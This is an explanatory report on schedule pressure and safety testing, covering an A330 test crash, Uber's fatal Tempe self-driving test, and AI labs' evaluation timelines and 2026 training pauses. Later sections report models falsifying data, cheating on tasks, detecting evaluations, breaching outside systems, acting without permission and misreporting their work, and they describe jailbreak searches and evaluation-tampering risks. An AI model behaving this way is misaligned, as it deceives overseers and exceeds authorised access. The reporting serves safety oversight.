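The third requirement is evidence connecting the two. The best evidence that lack of time mattered is that the commission related the incomplete briefing to the busy schedule of Warner, the chief test pilot. However, it blamed a crowded day rather than a certification deadline. If commercial pressure affected the flight, it may have done so mainly by filling Warner's day with demonstrations and publicity when he should have been preparing. The commission also suggested another explanation, that the crew had become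 complacent because the earlier tests had gone so well.

The transcript contains little to suggest a rush. Nobody mentions a deadline or asks to save time, and on one circuit Warner chose to fly slightly further before turning back towards the runway. The crew turned round quickly on the runway for the final takeoff, but that alone doesn't show why they did so. Before the last landing Warner had said they would take off again and do four more, so he was not trying to finish early, though a long list of remaining tests could have encouraged him to keep moving.

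The crash is therefore best treated as a case of weak preparation in which the role of time pressure is uncertain. Lack of time probably contributed to the poor briefing, but there is no comparable evidence that it led the crew to choose the wrong thrust or overlook the selected altitude.

### What Airbus changed

The commission recommended that Airbus reconsider its categories of test flights and who could be aboard, and by early August an Airbus spokeswoman said the company had already done so. The commission also wanted any planned change in the division of tasks during a flight to be authorised and included in the formal briefing.

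The day after the crash, an Airbus vice president said the company was unlikely to repeat the test under such extreme conditions. He did not know when testing could resume, because Airbus had no other A330 with Pratt & Whitney engines.

Airbus's bulletin also contained new advice for airline pilots to disconnect the autopilot and limit the aircraft's pitch if an engine failed at low speed. Airbus defined low speed as 125 knots or the lowest speed a pilot could select on the autopilot, whichever was higher. An airline crew could also lose an engine while the autopilot was levelling off, although Airbus had stressed that the test involved extreme conditions no commercial pilot would reproduce.

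The advice did not change the autopilot and depended on pilots recognising the problem quickly, which Warner's crew had not managed to do. In August the commission recommended tests of whether altitude capture was dangerous in normal airline use, and similar tests on other aircraft with comparable autopilots. Whatever the results, it wanted engineers to look for a way to give altitude capture the same protection as the autopilot's other modes.

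## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 21:58 on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the reactor and the two aircraft, the system being tested was an AI, and Uber was testing it on a public road with a 45 mph speed limit.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped. One employee sat in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Uber relied on her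 to stop the car because it had weakened or removed most of the other safeguards.

### What the software detected

The car located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

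When an object's classification changed, however, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right, but each time the software reclassified her, it disregarded the earlier positions that showed she was moving.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
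|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

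The car was about 350 feet away when its radar first detected her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible.

The NTSB writes at one point that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Its fuller description suggests that the missing crosswalk affected the prediction of her path rather than her classification. The system could predict that someone would cross mid-block, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

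Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without using crosswalks. Its software handled these pedestrians badly, but the company had trained its operators to look out for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely.

### The delay before braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or increasing the braking too abruptly. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. Uber called the delay "action suppression" and said it was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

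If the danger remained after one second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency, and immediate full braking could in principle have stopped it in about 68 feet. But the software also capped the rate of increase in braking at 5 metres per second cubed. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, even without the delay. This rough calculation suggests that the limits on braking mattered more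 than the delay.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons: their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course using a dummy and the same model of car, which either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

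### One operator, rarely checked

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. In September and October, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the driver, who now occasionally had to look away from the road. It also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention.

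The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

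Uber banned phone use at the wheel and listed dismissal as the penalty. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

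Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety management but had no experience in it. Arizona also required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car.

### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Two further factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk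 while impaired by drugs.

Arizona prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The order of the causes is debatable. The NTSB itself wrote that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures, and Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones. Uber should have expected that some would not be watching the road when the software failed. Vasquez broke a clear rule, but Uber relied on that rule more than the evidence justified.

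### The reported deadlines

In January 2018 Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving division, said the company planned to carry passengers without a human backup at about the same time as its competitors, which expected to do so by 2019 at the latest. Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018) reports that he gave no specific date and said the cars would first have to be proved safe, but added, "We're going aggressively too." Uber apparently had a more definite goal internally. The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday's fatal crash*, citing documents obtained by The New York Times, describes a plan to offer the public a driverless service by the end of 2018.

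Uber's cars were far from ready. The original Times report, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), drew on 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the Phoenix operation. It found Uber struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator, while Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, claimed nearly 5,600. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Waymo's came from California and a company can reduce interventions by changing when its software hands over control.

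Even so, they cast doubt on an explanation from Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, who wrote in a statement attached to the accident report that Uber had dropped the second person because "everything was going so well". A car that struggled to average 13 miles between interventions would have needed one on most laps of the Tempe route.

The most direct claim that a deadline affected safety comes from a 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal emails and documents. It reported that managers planned to take Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and were afraid he would cancel the project. They also planned a big public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017 a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for that event. Two days later,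 several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

In the email, the engineers gave safety as their reason. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres carried "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. They had some grounds for concern. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the board does not say how many followed sudden braking. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. That is a plausible second motive, but it was the employee's interpretation, not a reason the engineers had given.

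Business Insider wrote that the decision to turn off the car's ability to stop itself "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". A shorter Business Insider article dropped the "may" and named the April ride as a motive. The evidence supports the more cautious version, because the limit on bad experiences was for the year-end demonstration and Uber's interest in smooth rides predated both events. According to International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, documents that leaked before Khosrowshahi became chief executive showed that the company was already measuring the miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking.

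An Uber manager emailed executives about safety concerns days before the crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). The NTSB's report does not mention this email.

Uber told Business Insider that it had reviewed its safety procedures and made many changes. It said that only a few people had received bonuses for reaching milestones, and that it had recently abolished those bonuses. The replies that Business Insider published did not directly address the claim about the chief executive's ride. In its safety report, also published in November 2018, Uber conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi said those words several times at a staff meeting after the investigation appeared.

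The NTSB's report, published a year after Business Insider's investigation, includes none of the reporting on deadlines. It does not mention a launch date, demonstration or bonus. Its closest reference to schedule pressure is a footnote saying that some operators did their first week of training at their home base because of "timing constraints". Vasquez did hers in Tempe, but the board found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash. The report does not say whether investigators looked for schedule pressure, so the omission does not show that there was none.

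### How far the evidence goes

By the three-part standard, the deadline is reasonably well documented, though mostly by journalists who saw internal papers. There is no serious dispute that Uber weakened its checks, since the NTSB established this from the company's own data and statements. The connection between the two is stronger for some decisions than for others.

The evidence of schedule pressure is strongest for the removal of the second operator. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars, and employees told Business Insider that it let the company log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. Uber therefore weakened a check partly to test faster, though nobody on record tied the decision to a particular deadline.

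The main evidence linking schedule pressure to the limits on emergency braking is that the engineers' email came two days after the product document. The only reason recorded at the time was safety. The recorded reasons for disabling Volvo's braking system are technical. Uber and Volvo solved those problems within nine months of the crash, so they could perhaps have done so earlier, but there is no record that a lack of time prevented it. No evidence links the operator's phone use to a deadline.

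### What Uber changed before it resumed testing

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered its testing there suspended. Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. According to the NTSB, the company was still keeping to these limits when the board reported in November 2019.

By the time testing resumed, Uber had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. Its software now kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and accounted for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and allowed braking to build up four times as quickly. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a September 2018 version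 of the software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams. The NTSB judged that these changes only began to address the problems, and Uber expected its full safety management system to take four to five years.

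The pressure to show results remained. Business Insider reports that in September 2018, while the cars were still off public roads, the division's senior managers were told at a meeting, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019." But one of the new measures gave staff a way to resist such pressure by letting any employee in the division report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. The NTSB does not say who decided whether to grant such requests.

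## How much time AI safety testers get before a release

Uber tested its software on public roads, where a failure could kill someone immediately. AI laboratories try to find the dangers of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, before they release it. Much of this testing needs a nearly finished model, so it happens in the last weeks before launch, and a fixed launch date limits how long it can take.

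### What an evaluation involves

Testers first need the right version of the model. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gives outside organisations early versions of its models before launch. Those testing for cyber and biological dangers get versions with and without safeguards, so they can find out both what the model can do and what a user could get from it. Some testers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which may reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose.

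Tests of an early version only partly show what the final one can do. Anthropic tested several snapshots of its model Claude Opus 4.6 during training. Some did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. The company based its assessment on the highest score from any snapshot, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

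Testers often have to write new tests because models become too capable for the old ones. Opus 4.6 solved almost every problem in Cybench, a set of security challenges, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a test based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects.

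Testers then have to find a set-up that brings out the model's abilities, because a poor one makes it look weaker than it is. Part of the set-up is the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance when staff replaced the standard scaffold with an experimental one. A tester who only had time to try the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

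Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who did only 100 runs would have about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

Testers also have to interpret the results. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

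Finally, the findings have to reach the people in charge early enough to affect the decision. At Anthropic, the testing teams write a report and a separate internal team criticises it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal role under the company's safety framework, then decide what level of safeguards the model needs. Haste at this stage is easy to overlook because every test may already be complete.

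### From six months to a week

OpenAI had about six months to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times also reported that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. If so, a few weeks of testing with the methods of the time would have missed them.

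GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of OpenAI's new safety framework. That July, the Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

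A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the evaluations, also spoke anonymously and confirmed that they had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He considered a week sufficient but said it was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

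This is stronger evidence of schedule pressure than anything in the documents on the A330 crash. The date was fixed, the check was compressed, and someone from the team responsible acknowledged the pressure. The dispute is about whether that pressure made the tests worse. The team had held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, which was a sensible way to save days. But it also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them, a problem the preparations did not solve.

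OpenAI's leaders had also approved a fallback. If the results were alarming, the company would release an older version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a kind of stopping rule, and it was useful because it made the new version much easier to reject. However, nobody seems to have defined what would count as alarming, and under the plan the launch would stay on schedule whatever the tests found.

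The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark is at most evidence of an earlier pattern.

Nine months after the Post's article, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, reportedly to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later that month. One current tester called this "reckless". According to City AM, some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests of nearly final models.

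The testers' complaints were largely anonymous, and City AM's summary includes no confirmation from a company representative like the one the Post obtained for GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4 may also overstate the change, because six months was the time for all of that model's testing, while only some individual testers reported having just a few days.

### What testers had in 2026

In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share one capped connection to the model, so they could not run large tests before the launch. These testers were also anonymous, and evaluators have an interest in getting more access. But the companies' own documents show that some testing periods lasted only a few days.

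The UK's AISI reportedly had no time to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic withheld the model from the institute. It had never done so before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A government spokesperson told ITPro that the two were still working together. This may have been a single decision rather than a new policy.

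| Model and release | Tester | Time allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers in general | About six months | Financial Times, via City AM |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Washington Post, via the Sun Journal |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers | Less than a week, reportedly | Financial Times, via City AM |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access from four weeks before release | METR |
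| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days of testing | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Access from 24 January; system card public by 6 February | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (limited preview) | METR | Not stated | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with high-volume access to the model's reasoning | OpenAI |
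| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release, reportedly | The Next Web |

The periods are not strictly comparable. METR's four weeks ran from first access to release, but AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were the time it spent testing, and it may have had access for longer. The table shows that outside testers sometimes had only days with leading models in 2026, but not how typical that was or whether the periods were still shrinking, because nobody publishes the figures consistently. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, describes the kinds of access OpenAI provided but not how long METR had it.

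The companies themselves have longer to test their models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the model's safeguards.

### Whether less time means worse testing

Automation lets testers run many tests in a few days. Apollo ran Astra at least 30,000 times on a single simulated task during its three-day test. OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting round a model's safeguards. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, or about 80 years on one such chip. AISI has released a tool that ends a series of test runs once the estimate is precise enough, which frees computing time for less certain results.

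Skilled testers can also find weaknesses quickly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The year before, the institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CEPA, a think tank, OpenAI fixed those in GPT-5 before release. The law firm Burges Salmon credits such discoveries to deep access and sustained contact with the company. Both may matter as much as the number of days testers get.

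Testers also need time to check the repairs. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not verify the final version, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that it was safe. Lack of time may not have been what stopped AISI, but a second round of tests is an obvious thing to cut when testers find a fault shortly before a launch.

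Companies can save time at the end by starting tests earlier, as Anthropic did when it tested snapshots of Opus 4.6 throughout training. UK AISI also tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model. Companies can also release a model in stages. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and kept testing its safeguards during that period.

None of this helps much if the model recognises the test. When Apollo examined Opus 4.6, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo expected that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic published a joint summary stating that the testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

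Apollo had a similar problem with Astra. About half of the model's samples at the highest reasoning setting included suspicions that it was being tested. Although Apollo had run thousands of tests, it believed that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about how the model would behave outside them, because of this awareness and the "limited evaluation window". Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness.

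These are the clearest cases of a short testing period limiting what testers could conclude, because the testers said so and the companies published their statements. But a few more days might not have been enough. In UK AISI's simulated cyber tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting that the targets were fake, and OpenAI says follow-up experiments on that question are still under way.

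Harder tests are also expensive, and a later launch date would not provide the money for them. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his firm for a tougher cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with harmful aims could in principle have interfered with its own test. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6, but this reasoning is somewhat circular because some of the evidence came from the same evaluation. The company also warned that teams short of time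 might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It did not mention a particular deadline, and there is no sign that any result was wrong, but the disclosure is a rare first-hand admission that time pressure affected how a laboratory tested a model.

Outsiders usually know too little about the tests to judge them directly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports on chemical and biological tests against a list of details a good report should include. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether the testers could recheck the final version, and whether the testers thought they had seen enough to reach a conclusion, than from knowing how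 many days an evaluation lasted.

Testers are not entirely free to answer such questions. OpenAI requires outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews what they publish. METR says it did not change its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol because of that review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies provide access voluntarily, and that short testing periods seem to result from this.

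It may also be a mistake to focus on the weeks before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that release is no longer the important barrier to harm, because a capable model with harmful aims would already do damage during training or internal testing. If he is right, an extra month of testing before a launch would come too late to prevent that damage.

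## Releases, pauses and cancellations at AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026 AI laboratories held back several models and also interrupted training and testing well before release. OpenAI published dated statements about most of its decisions on the Astra models, so these decisions are the best documented. Many of the holds, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, followed incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during training or testing.

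The accidents were puzzling because people carried on. At the AI laboratories, most of the decisions were to stop, so any schedule pressure would show mainly in how much work a pause covered, how soon it ended and what the laboratory had checked by then.

### OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

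OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. In either case, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that a Critical model requires.

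This stopping rule sets a weak condition for resuming. Read literally, it requires OpenAI only to write the standards down, although the framework also calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leaders, who also have launches to deliver, make the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

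### August: a suspicion, a pause and a restart

After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on suspicion, which is also enough to put a test on hold under the US Air Force Test Center's rules.

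But OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and let the rest continue. This can be reconciled with the framework's instruction to halt in two ways. OpenAI may have thought that the instruction did not apply until it confirmed that the threshold had been reached, or it may have regarded the stricter requirements as the standards needed under the rule. Its announcement repeated the definition of Critical but did not mention the instruction to halt.

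Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the timing of the release was unclear, and quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of "plans to delay the release". OpenAI presumably had a release date in mind, but its August statements do not give one, so the length of the delay is unknown.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense and gave no dates, so the public apparently learned of it only after it ended. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold.

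According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI stopped only some parts of training, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The headline makes the pause sound broader than it was.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the July breach of Hugging Face and the early results for Astra. It presented the pause as its own judgement, writing that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards, and did not cite a threshold that required it. It also said it needed an approach beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way, so OpenAI was revising its rules while applying them to Astra.

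That is not necessarily a bad sign. The framework's thresholds mainly concern what a model can do, but the July breach had shown that a model could cause harm during testing. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, not every training run or test that used tools. It then extended the monitoring, which required roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored work itself.

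The statement also contained an unusually precise stopping rule. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Like the US Navy's rule for unexpected test results, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

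OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. It had planned to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards in smaller runs first, which resembles the build-up approach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, but does not report what the smaller runs showed. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

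### 1 to 3 September: release at the Critical level

*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The model had scored 100 per cent on an existing test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that material from that test had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built another from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

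In the same statement, OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient for release. It began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its suspicion. At first, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI announced the danger and the release together, which was not improper because it had spent several weeks preparing. But this meant the public saw no period in which OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was Critical and halted its development, so the strictest part of the framework was never clearly tested.

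OpenAI supported its decision by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to get round its cyber safeguards, while Sol refused 59 per cent. In another test, Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56 per cent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

The UK's AI Security Institute, however, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but whether Astra was OpenAI's "most aligned model to date", as the company described it, clearly depended on the scenario. OpenAI was still running a new wave of attacks on its own safeguards two days before the rollout, and one outside tester, Apollo Research, had only three days with the model.

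OpenAI used "we" throughout its August and September statements without specifying who decided, and it did not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leaders followed the group's advice.

### Late September: a second pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September, an incident involving a research model in training tested the new monitoring. Mint reports that the system raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, the teams took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed them in August.

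OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, and disclosed this on 25 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November statement, the stop lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, so the stop must have begun around the day of the incident. OpenAI acted promptly this time, but it did not announce the resumption until 23 October.

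The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, states that in between, OpenAI barred the models from the internet during training and tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified this.

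The September incident also casts doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had resumed its largest run because it had improved isolation and monitoring, but isolation failed again 23 days later. In November it announced a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That would help if OpenAI's difficulty on 20 September was carrying out the decision to stop, but much less if it was making the decision.

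On 28 September, while training was still stopped, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model involved in the incident. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done.

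Jain described the problem as a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 had improved at this. But it also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. The framework's thresholds measure dangerous abilities, not faults of conduct like these. The published interviews give no figure for "the bar", so the decision seems to have rested on judgement.

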